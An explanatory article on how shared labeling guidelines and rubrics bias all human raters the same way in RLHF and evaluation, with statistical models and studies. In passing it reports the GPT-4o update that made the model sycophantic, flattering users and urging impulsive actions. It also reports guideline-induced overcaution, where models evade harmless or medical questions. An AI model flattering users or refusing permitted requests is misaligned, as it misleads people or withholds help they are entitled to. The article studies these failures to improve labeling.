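# How shared labeling guidelines and rubrics bias all raters in the same direction

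## What is shared rater bias, and why does adding raters not remove it?

Shared rater bias, also called common-mode bias, is an error that points in the same direction for everyone who labels a set of data. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train and test language models on human judgments. People called raters judge which of a model's outputs are better, and developers use their answers to change the model or compare it with others. Raters on the same project usually work from a single labeling guideline, the written instructions that set out what counts as a good answer. Some guidelines take the form of a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points or an order of priority. Sometimes the rater is a language model, called a model grader.

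Raters differ in strictness, attention and taste. The usual remedy is to average several labels for each item, which works well on errors that vary from one rater to the next. But if the guideline leans towards caution or thoroughness, everyone who follows it leans the same way, and so does the average.

### From the guideline to the trained model

Much of the concern about guidelines comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats that procedure as the standard one.

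OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them with a screening test. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Companies that buy labels from a vendor do something similar. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, the buyer and vendor agree on intricate instructions, including corner cases and priorities, once they have a contract.

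The raters then make preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, since all the responses may be wrong.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

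P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The score difference is therefore the log odds that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This loss is the same whether a choice reflects quality or a quirk of the instructions.

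In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The guideline influences the policy only through these scores, and optimising for them can enlarge a small bias that the raters took from the guideline.

### What averaging removes

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical treatment of human labeling, starts from the classical measurement-error model, in which an observed response is a true value plus a random error. For raters who share a document it helps to split the error further:

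label = true value + guideline effect + rater effect + noise

The guideline effect is the amount by which the document moves the label of this item for everybody. The rater effect is how far one person sits above or below the rest of the team, and noise is what changes from one label to the next, such as a slip or a hurried reading. Suppose that rater effects and noise are independent and average out to zero over the pool of possible raters. Now n raters label the item once each and someone takes the mean:

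error of the mean = guideline effect + average of n rater effects + average of n noise terms

The guideline effect is the same in every label, so averaging n labels leaves it unchanged. The rater effects and noise partly cancel. If their combined standard deviation is σ for a single label, it is σ/√n for the average. The expected squared error of the mean is then g² + σ²/n, where g is the guideline effect. As n grows, the second term goes to zero and the error approaches g².

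For example, a guideline might push every label on a rating scale up by 0.3 points, while individual raters' labels vary with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Raters | Random part | Guideline part | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared shared bias and the squared random error. Five raters are much better than one, but going from five to a hundred costs twenty times as much and only reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.31. It also makes the estimate look far more trustworthy than it is. With five raters, a 95% interval extends about half a point either side of the mean and will usually include the true value. With a hundred, it extends only about 0.12 either side of a mean that is about 0.3 too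 high, so it will usually miss the true value.

The argument that adding raters removes error assumes that their errors are independent. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) proves that the noise variance in the mean of k raters falls as 1/k, but only for errors that are independent and average zero. The proof includes no error shared by all raters, so the mean converges on the true judgment by construction. The standard model of RLHF also leaves out shared error. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that researchers often model feedback as the response of one human plus random noise, and they call that model misspecified. Their alternative has many humans, each responding in a particular context, and a guideline would fit naturally into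 that context. They also described the choice of instructions as a "second layer of arbitrary choice", after the choice of raters, and knew of no public research on its effects at the time.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) comes closest to the decomposition above. Its raters are language models that estimate how exposed various occupational tasks are to AI. It splits each rating into the intended quantity, a deviation shared by all raters, a deviation specific to one rater, and a leftover error. Averaging over a varied panel shrinks the last two but cannot reduce the shared deviation. The same is true of people who work from one document, and they may also share deviations that the document did not cause. Lambert gives the example of sycophancy, a preference for answers that flatter or agree with the user. Raters may already have this preference, and instruction writers seldom think to address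 it. Guidelines cause only part of the shared bias, though probably the part that is easiest to change.

### What comparisons cancel

Preference comparisons remove some shared error. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so a guideline that raised every response's score by the same amount would not affect the reward model. The error remains when the guideline's effect depends on a feature that one response has and the other lacks.

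*Wrong Together* (2026) measured this kind of cancellation in the errors of several user simulators (programs that stand in for human users) on questions across a number of countries. The simulators shared 58% of their error variance. About 65% of that shared part was constant across countries and dropped out of comparisons between countries, which left a shared component equal to 21% of the original error variance. Mean absolute error fell only from 0.199 to 0.166. There is no reason to expect the same proportions from human raters, but the constant part of their shared error cancels in the same way.

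Suppose a guideline gives credit for caveats, and this adds 0.3 to a response's reward, measured in log odds rather than the rating points above. If two responses are equally good and only one has caveats, raters following the guideline will pick that one 57% of the time, when an unbiased team would split evenly. A reward model trained on one label for each of a million such pairs will still learn, very precisely, that caveats are worth 0.3.

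Majority voting makes a shared bias worse. If five raters vote independently on each pair, the response with caveats wins the majority vote about 64% of the time, and with 101 raters it wins about 93% of the time, so a slight lean in individual raters becomes a strong one in the final dataset. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a study of instructions for crowd workers, argues that when workers share a systematic bias, the independence that aggregation relies on fails, and aggregation can amplify the bias.

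### Why agreement does not reveal it

Checking how often raters agree is a natural test of label quality, but adding 0.3 to every label in a dataset would leave the gaps between raters unchanged. In *Wrong Together*, the measure of disagreement depends only on how the simulators deviate from one another, so it doesn't detect the error they share. *Nine Raters, One Index* also concludes that examining a panel by itself cannot separate a deviation common to all raters from the quantity being measured.

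Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second set of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers they had trained on. These results are good evidence that the reward models had not just learned the preferences of a few individuals, but they don't test for a bias common to all the labelers, because held-out labelers would share that bias if they worked from the same instructions.

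Agreement can make a wrong label look well supported. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking labels one judgment at a time, illustrates this with a preference pair in which the first rater picks the longer response, though it is worse. A second judge reviews the label and passes it, and so does a third. If the system treats the reviews as independent, its confidence in the label rises each time.

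Suppose a reviewer passes a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Starting from even odds, two passes from independent reviewers raise the probability that the label is correct to 88%, and five raise it to over 99%. But if all the reviewers prefer longer answers, they may also pass a wrong label 80% of the time when it favors the longer answer. A pass is then equally likely whether the label is correct or wrong, so even after five passes the probability is still 50%. Yang and colleagues prove that under a persistent shared bias, methods that assume independent judgments can become arbitrarily confident in an incorrect label.

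### Can a guideline be biased if it defines the right answer?

The argument so far depends on there being a true value that the guideline can miss. One might reply that no such value exists. Whether a response is "better" is partly a matter of taste or policy, the developer is entitled to choose the policy, and the guideline records that choice. On this view, the guideline cannot be wrong, so any rater who departs from it is making an error.

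The reply has some merit, but how much depends on a distinction that *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, dataset builders ask raters for their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, they ask raters to set those views aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guideline. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues consider neither superior and advise dataset builders to choose one deliberately.

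They also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 60 UK-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They deliberately chose hard cases, posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive group's question with only a short definition of hate speech, to separate the effect of the detailed guidelines from the effect of changing the question.

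| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: own view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control: short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines raised kappa far above its level in both other groups (p < 0.001). The short definition had no measurable effect, and the control group disagreed on many of the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that raters with little instruction fall back on their own opinions.

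The experiment was small and covered one topic, and it measured how closely raters matched each other, not which way their labels moved. It still bears directly on the decomposition above. A detailed guideline shrinks the rater effect, which averaging would have reduced anyway, and leaves mostly the guideline's own effect in the labels. If the guideline is wrong, a kappa of 0.78 means that nearly all raters are wrong in the same way. Project managers may well read the same figure as a sign of quality, since agreement is the usual, though noisy, measure of quality in prescriptive work.

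Within a prescriptive project, then, the objection holds. If the target is whatever the guideline prescribes, the guideline effect is zero by definition and only raters can err. But Röttger and colleagues count it as a benefit of written guidelines that people can review, challenge and disagree with them, and there would be little point in challenging a guideline if it were correct by definition. Developers write guidelines for a purpose, and a guideline can serve that purpose badly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) accordingly defines systematic error as a consistent departure from the construct the researcher intended to measure.

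A tilt in the ratings is an error when raters who follow the guideline correctly still consistently depart from a target that someone can identify without consulting the guideline. The two most common targets are what the guideline's writers intended and what the model's users need.

Labeling instructions can differ from what the researchers who write them want. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they asked labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". A labeler who followed the training instructions could therefore prefer a response that the researchers, by their own account, would have ranked lower. The researchers knew this and accepted it because the alternative required design decisions they preferred to postpone. Instructions can also introduce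 a bias their writers never wanted, as when instructions meant to prevent harm produce a model that evades harmless questions.

The guideline's authors are the natural judges of what they intended. They can go through a sample of comparisons without consulting the guideline, choose the responses they actually want, and check whether the raters' choices differ from theirs in a consistent direction. This check is weaker if they wrote the guideline recently and still have its criteria in mind.

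Labelers are not good judges of what users need. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers did not write the prompts and could misread what a user wanted, and that they could not see where a response would end up. Only the person who asked can say with much authority whether the answer was useful. Users also want different things. A business that builds on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences.

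A guideline can express exactly what its writers want and still be biased against users. If a company decides that its model should refuse most medical questions, and raters label responses accordingly, better labeling won't help users with medical questions, because the problem is the policy. The problem won't show up in the labels either, because raters who follow instructions to set aside their own views don't record their objections. The prescriptive group in the hate speech experiment, for example, was told to disregard any personal feeling about whether a post was hateful.

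## How does a written instruction tilt every rater the same way?

Raters who have to set aside their own views, like the prescriptive group in the hate speech experiment, rely on the written instructions. The people who write the instructions can push all the raters in one direction, often without meaning to, by how they rank the criteria, what wording and examples they choose, which cases they leave out, and whether they list criteria that are easy to check next to ones that are hard to check.

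### The order of priority

Suppose a user asks what 350°F is in Celsius and how to adjust the temperature for a fan oven. One answer explains the conversion formula, recommends lowering the temperature by about 20°C for a fan oven and suggests checking the food early. But it omits the step of subtracting 32, so it gives 194°C. The other answer is one line that gives the correct figure, about 177°C, and ignores the fan oven.

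Raters may agree on all of this. Say that on a five-point scale they give the long answer 5 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, and the short answer 2 for completeness and 5 for accuracy. Their preference then depends on which criterion comes first in the guideline. If they must compare completeness first and use accuracy only to break ties, every rater picks the long answer. If the authors swap the two criteria, every rater picks the short one. A points rubric in which the first criterion counts double has the same effect:

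| Answer | Completeness | Accuracy | Total if completeness counts double | Total if accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with an error | 5 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Short and correct | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

Real raters don't score so uniformly. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, about 83% of raters will pick the long answer when completeness counts double, and about 17% will when accuracy counts double. A majority vote of five raters would pick it 96% of the time under the first rubric and 4% under the second.

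The order of accuracy and completeness in the guidelines matters only when the two conflict, because an answer that is better on both wins either way. If one pair in ten has such a conflict, reversing the order can change at most a tenth of the labels. But a reward model learns how to weigh accuracy against completeness largely from those pairs.

Guidelines that rank criteria often allow exceptions. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, but to rate the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. Labelers had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant, which leaves room for random rater error. But when the exception didn't apply, the rule still pushed all of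 them towards the more cautious output.

Screening can make raters even more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates rank outputs and flag sensitive content, then compared the results with the researchers' own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators each labeled 20 practice pairs and had to match at least 80% of the labels the researchers had agreed on. Such screening helps find careful raters, but it also turns away people who would have weighed the criteria differently, so any bias in the researchers' judgments passes to the whole team.

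Even an explicit order of criteria can be questionable. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students rated responses from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance and substance, in that order of importance. Applied strictly, this order would rank a fluent but irrelevant answer above a clumsy, relevant one. The researchers may have put fluency first to catch gibberish, which their definition of fluency mentions.

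Some projects ask raters to judge only one criterion. *PADMÉ* (2026), a method for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, told raters to ignore everything except the named criterion and warned that a conversation could fail the task and still be the better one. Asking raters which of two replies is more harmful similarly leaves usefulness out of the label. These labels are sound for the question raters were asked, but they become biased if someone later treats them as judgments of overall quality.

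Outsiders often can't tell which order of priority a developer used. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, quotes the InstructGPT priorities but found no mention of one for GPT-4 and later work.

### Examples and wording that raters copy

Guideline writers include examples for raters to follow, but raters may take more from them than the writers intended. Hansen and Søgaard (2021) call this unintended influence guideline bias. Their paper, *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studies two collections of conversations in which a person played a digital assistant.

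In one collection, assistants asked users about their taste in movies. The assistants' guidelines had 324 words, of which 20 were forms of the word "like", and more than half of the sentences contained it. The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of conversations. When they did, 58% of users also used the verb in their first reply.

People might say "like" anyway when they talk about movies, so Hansen and Søgaard ran a small experiment to test whether a question's wording affects the verb people use. They asked crowd workers to imagine a question about which movies they "like", "love" or "prefer" and to write a reply, collecting 40 replies for each verb. Workers were significantly more likely to use the verb in their question. This shows that people copy a word from a prompt, though the workers saw only a question and no full guideline.

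The copying made a model trained on the conversations look better than it was. Hansen and Søgaard trained BERT, a language model, to detect sentences that express a movie preference. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100. BERT scored 79.1 on held-out conversations from the same collection. Its score was 5.3 points lower when they replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about", and 13.2 points lower on sentences from Reddit.

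The guideline probably accounts for only part of the larger drop. Replacing "like" with "love" barely changed the score, and Reddit comments differ from transcribed speech in many ways. When Hansen and Søgaard varied the verb in a fifth of the training cases, the Reddit score rose by only 1.6 points, though a more thorough rewrite might have raised it further.

The other collection contained conversations about booking movie tickets, and its creators had used two guidelines that listed the details in different orders. The movie title came before the city in 75% of conversations when the guideline listed the title first, and in 57% when it listed the city first. The order had little effect on the theater's name, which came after the movie title in 86% of conversations when the guideline listed the theater first and 88% when it listed the theater last. The order of the instructions seems to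 have mattered mainly where speakers had no strong habit.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same problem in 14 benchmarks, which are standard datasets for testing language models. Crowd workers wrote the items after reading instructions with example questions. The researchers found the most frequent word pattern in each benchmark's examples and counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, the pattern occurred in about 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected items. In a benchmark on how long events last, every example question used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions that workers wrote for the test set, although they could have asked for the duration in other words.

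In five benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' data than in the examples. In one, about 36% of the example questions used the same phrase to ask for a name, compared with about 59% of the collected questions.

Parmar and colleagues argue that patterns aren't common simply because they suit the task, since benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. For two of the benchmarks, they also compared data collected with and without examples, and the dominant pattern was much less frequent without them. This comparison is the stronger evidence, but it covers only two benchmarks.

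They then trained models on seven of the benchmarks. The smaller models scored about 7% lower on average on items without the pattern than on items with it, and the larger models about 3% lower. One of their remedies is to show each worker a different random sample of examples. In the decomposition above, this would turn some of the guideline effect into a rater effect, which averaging can reduce.

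Both studies concern people who write text rather than choose between texts, so the results apply most directly to the part of RLHF in which labelers write demonstrations for the model to imitate. For judging, Hansen and Søgaard offer only a plausible example. If a guideline for marking up grammar dwells on one unusual construction, annotators may label similar sentences by analogy with it, and so may agree with one another more on those sentences. Similarly, raters whose guideline shows three examples of good answers, all with bullet points, could come to treat bullet points as a mark of quality, but neither study tested this.

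### Cases the guideline leaves open

When a guideline does not cover a case, raters have to decide it themselves. Raters with similar habits or backgrounds tend to decide it the same way, so the gap can bias them in the same direction rather than adding only random error.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm. Some annotators favored responses that referred the user to a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues offer this as an example of annotators relying on personal biases when instructions are underspecified, and they warn that such biases can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. They don't report how many annotators did this or where they lived, so the example doesn't measure the problem.

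A habit shared by a minority of raters can be enough to tilt the majority vote. Suppose that 30% of raters always prefer the response with the hotline number, and the other 70% see no difference and choose at random. The response with the number then wins 65% of individual comparisons and about 76% of majority votes among five raters. In the decomposition above, rater effects averaged out to zero over the pool of possible raters. Here they don't, so hiring more people from the same pool would only make that response more likely to win the vote. Hiring raters from other countries could help, because they would be less likely to know the number or consider it useful.

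The people who write the guideline can also close the gap. Mu and colleagues describe researchers taking care to write safety-labeling instructions specific enough for different annotators to reach the same judgment. In their simplified example for a request the model should refuse, annotators give 7 points out of 7 to a short apology with a statement that the model can't comply. They deduct a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and give 1 point to a response with disallowed content. Mu and colleagues then turned rules of this kind into a reward that a model grader computes. If researchers discover a gap only after collection, they may have to relabel the data or collect more.

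When a written rule fills a gap in the instructions, the guideline's writers make the decision instead of the raters. The raters will then agree, but the writers may have chosen badly, for instance by requiring a style of apology that users find cold.

People may also fail to look for a problem that a written standard covers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, that made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), internal experts had spent significant time talking with the model before the release. They were judging whether its responses felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

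The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI describes the testers as people who had internalized the Spec. Yet sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Its post does not make clear whether the testers failed to raise the problem or had not been asked to look for it, and it does not include their instructions.

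Some testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The testers did not cause the sycophancy. OpenAI initially thought that several changes to training, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal that limited it. The case suggests that a general standard may not be enough to make people check for a specific fault, but it is weak evidence about labeling guidelines.

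### Easy criteria that stand in for hard ones

A rater can see at a glance whether an answer is polite or neatly formatted, and length is especially easy to judge. Checking whether the answer is true may take an hour of research. If the guideline asks for both truth and these visible qualities, and the rater has five minutes, the visible qualities are likely to decide the label. All raters face the same difference in effort, so they lean the same way.

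Sometimes researchers themselves replace a hard question with easier ones. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class or contained sexual or violent content. Each of these covers only one way an output could do harm.

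The labeling interface can also tilt raters. In *PADMÉ*, raters could open the list of the agent's tools and the policy it had to follow, but both documents were closed by default, and the researchers told raters they wouldn't need them for most pairs. That saves time and may well be true, but an agent can break its policy in a way that raters notice only if they open the document.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* takes the opposite approach. According to its guidelines, annotators commonly settle on a preference after skimming the first few paragraphs, so they had to write down what the query asked for, read both reports in full, and compare them on four dimensions before choosing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences, let annotators check facts with a search engine, which makes accuracy easier to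 judge.

The most detailed evidence comes from schools. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) cites a study by Rezaei and Lovorn in which people graded a piece of writing with and without a rubric. The writing's mechanics influenced the graders more than its content did, even when they used the rubric.

Humphry and Heldsinger examined a state testing program in Western Australia, in which about 200 raters a year marked stories by about 87,000 students. The rubric had nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary and text organization, and most were scored on the same scale, from 0 to 7. About 55% of students received the same score on at least seven of the nine. Total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a student who gets all ones, all twos or all threes. The same students' results in reading and mathematics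 had no such peaks.

Psychologists would normally call this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate score. To test that explanation, Humphry and Heldsinger had 27 raters mark 632 texts, each on only one criterion, so nine people scored each text and none knew the others' scores. The pattern persisted, so it did not come from individual raters carrying their scores over from one criterion to another. The test doesn't fully exclude a halo effect, because a rater who marks only spelling can still form an impression of the whole story.

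They then found that some of the rubric's descriptions overlapped. A story with "a beginning and a complication", which earned a 2 for form, almost necessarily had the "two or more connected ideas" that earned a 2 for organization. Rewriting the overlapping descriptions reduced the pattern only modestly in a trial with 20 raters and 300 texts. Next, a team studied about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish. Vocabulary kept seven levels, but paragraphing had only three. The three peaks had appeared in each of the five years before the change and in none of the three years after it.

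Humphry and Heldsinger conclude that the main cause was the grid layout, which gave every criterion the same number of levels. If a criterion has more levels than raters can tell apart, they have to make up distinctions, and they may rely on their overall impression or on the score they gave another criterion. The conclusion is plausible, but the new rubric also had different criteria and descriptions, and the study compared students in different years. Humphry and Heldsinger acknowledge that they have not shown that the result holds for other rubrics.

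The flawed rubric had a slightly higher reliability index, 0.96 against 0.94, because scores that move together inflate the index. A rubric with many criteria can therefore look precise while containing little more information than a single judgment. If k criteria have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With nine criteria, the standard deviation of the average is 0.33σ if the errors are independent and 0.91σ if their correlation is 0.8, so adding criteria that share an error helps about as little as adding raters who share one.

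Rubrics for AI outputs often use the same grid. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines have annotators rate each response on five axes, each with a five-point scale, before ranking the responses. The layout alone does not show that the five scores move together, but someone with the data could check for the pattern that Humphry and Heldsinger found.

### Opinions that raters form during the task

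Raters depend more on cues like these when they have no settled opinion. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference at the moment someone asks for it, using whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" than when they hear "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same thing happens when raters judge AI outputs, especially on questions of value. They note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

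Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each person rated similar items in two existing datasets that use a 100-point scale. They counted a pair of items as inconsistent if the person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. The share of inconsistent pairs was 19.9% in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and essentially the same request in different words at 0. Among prompts the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

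The researchers also classified 44 cases in which one person had given the same exchange clearly different ratings. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to the rater forming a preference on the spot. In one of the 14, a rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case, and it covers only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common such judgments are among ratings in general.

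Much of this is random rater error, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent raters also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent, so the link could partly reflect how people use the scale. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

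The analysis of prompt wording also rests on only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent in meaning. More importantly for guidelines, the researchers never varied the instructions, so they showed only that some raters respond to the wording of the item. It is reasonable to infer that the guideline would also influence raters without a firm view, and since everyone reads the same guideline, their judgments would shift in the same direction. Testing that inference requires giving comparable groups of raters different instructions for the same items.

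## How far do labels move when only the instructions change?

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on news articles in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. They recruited 354 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read six articles from a set of 300 and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that the article contained each of four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias (what background information an article includes or leaves out). This produced 8,496 ratings.

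For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different concepts from earlier research, and a short and a long version of each. They assigned every rater one of these six texts at random. The question and the scale were the same for everyone, and all 300 articles received ratings under every definition. The three definitions of linguistic bias produced these results:

| Definition of linguistic bias | Example of biased wording given to raters | Mean rating |
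|---|---|---|
| Word choice that nudges readers to like or dislike someone | "Police crushed a mob after midnight." | 3.77 |
| Grammar that shifts or hides responsibility | "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." | 3.40 |
| Demeaning or stigmatizing labels for people | "The neighborhood is being overrun by junkies." | 2.97 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so raters with the word-choice definition leaned towards calling the articles biased, while raters with the labels definition leaned towards calling them unbiased. The gap between the two groups is 0.80 points, although one of the paper's tables lists it as 0.84.

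Some of this gap is expected, because raters who follow the narrower definition should find less bias. The word-choice definition mentions labels along with adjectives, verbs and metaphors, so a demeaning label counts as biased under both definitions, while a loaded verb counts only under the word-choice one. Wessel and colleagues also chose definitions as far apart as they could defend. The experiment therefore measures how much a guideline writer can change raters' judgments by deciding what a term means, which is a bigger change than rewording a sentence.

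The effects were smaller for the other kinds of bias. The mean rating for gender bias was 2.33 when the definition concerned which gender an article quotes and treats as expert, 2.02 when it concerned stereotypes, and 2.03 when it concerned irrelevant details such as a person's looks. For political and context bias, the largest gaps between definitions were about 0.2 points.

Longer wording of the same concept mattered little. The short versions had one or two sentences and one example, and the long versions added more explanation and two more examples. The long versions raised the mean for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50, but length had no detectable effect for the other three kinds of bias. Labeling guidelines often grow because their writers add exceptions and rulings on borderline cases, which can change what raters look for, but the experiment did not test such additions.

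Raters found all the definitions about equally clear, and their political orientation and attitudes to gender changed the ratings by less than 0.1 points, so neither clarity nor raters' views explain why ratings differed between definitions. The same definitions shifted the ratings of four language models more than those of people in nearly every comparison.

### Why 4.4% of the variance still matters

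The choice of definition accounts for only 4.4% of the variance in the ratings of linguistic bias. The mean ratings under the three definitions differ from their average, 3.38, by +0.39, +0.02 and −0.41, which gives a variance of about 0.107. The total variance of the ratings is about 2.4. The other 95.6% comes from differences between articles and between raters, and from noise.

Having several people rate the same article reduces much of that remainder, but not the effect of the definition. The study's agreement figures imply that ratings of the same article for linguistic bias under the same definition have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The table shows what happens to a typical article as the number of ratings grows, assuming that the errors are independent and roughly normal and that the definition moves every article by the same amount.

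| Ratings averaged | Chance the average is above 3.5, word-choice definition | Chance the average is above 3.5, labels definition | Share of variance due to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 35% | 5% |
| 5 | 66% | 20% | 21% |
| 25 | 83% | 3% | 57% |
| 100 | 97% | under 1% | 84% |

The definition has little influence on the result when each article gets one rating, but with 25 ratings it mostly determines whether the project labels this article biased. The definition's share of the variance in single ratings therefore understates its effect on a dataset that averages many ratings per article.

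Labels for clear cases change less when the instructions change. Wessel and colleagues found that for linguistic, gender and political bias, ratings changed the most between definitions for articles with average ratings near the middle of the scale. This is partly due to the scale itself, because ratings have little room to move for an article that nearly everyone rates 1.

### What low agreement does and does not imply

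About 15% of the combinations of article and definition had ratings from two to four people, so the researchers could measure agreement among raters with the same definition. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.39 across all the ratings. It was 0.56 for political bias, 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The overall figure is higher than three of the four separate ones, probably because it also reflects raters' agreement that context bias is more common than gender bias.

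These figures are low. Two people with the same definition of linguistic bias often disagree about the same article, so one or two ratings are not a reliable label for it. The study also cannot show which articles change from biased to unbiased when the definition changes, because most combinations had a single rater.

Low agreement does not mean that the gap between the definitions arose by chance. Each mean for linguistic bias comes from about 700 ratings, so individual differences largely average out. The analysis overstates its certainty because it accounts for repeated ratings of the same article but not for repeated ratings by the same person. In the worst case, each person's six ratings would be perfectly correlated, and each mean would rest on only about 118 independent ratings. The 0.80 gap would still be about four times its standard error, which would be about 0.2.

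The results for political and context bias are weaker than the result for gender bias. If the correlation between one person's ratings were even 0.2, neither would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but the gender bias result would still pass by a wide margin.

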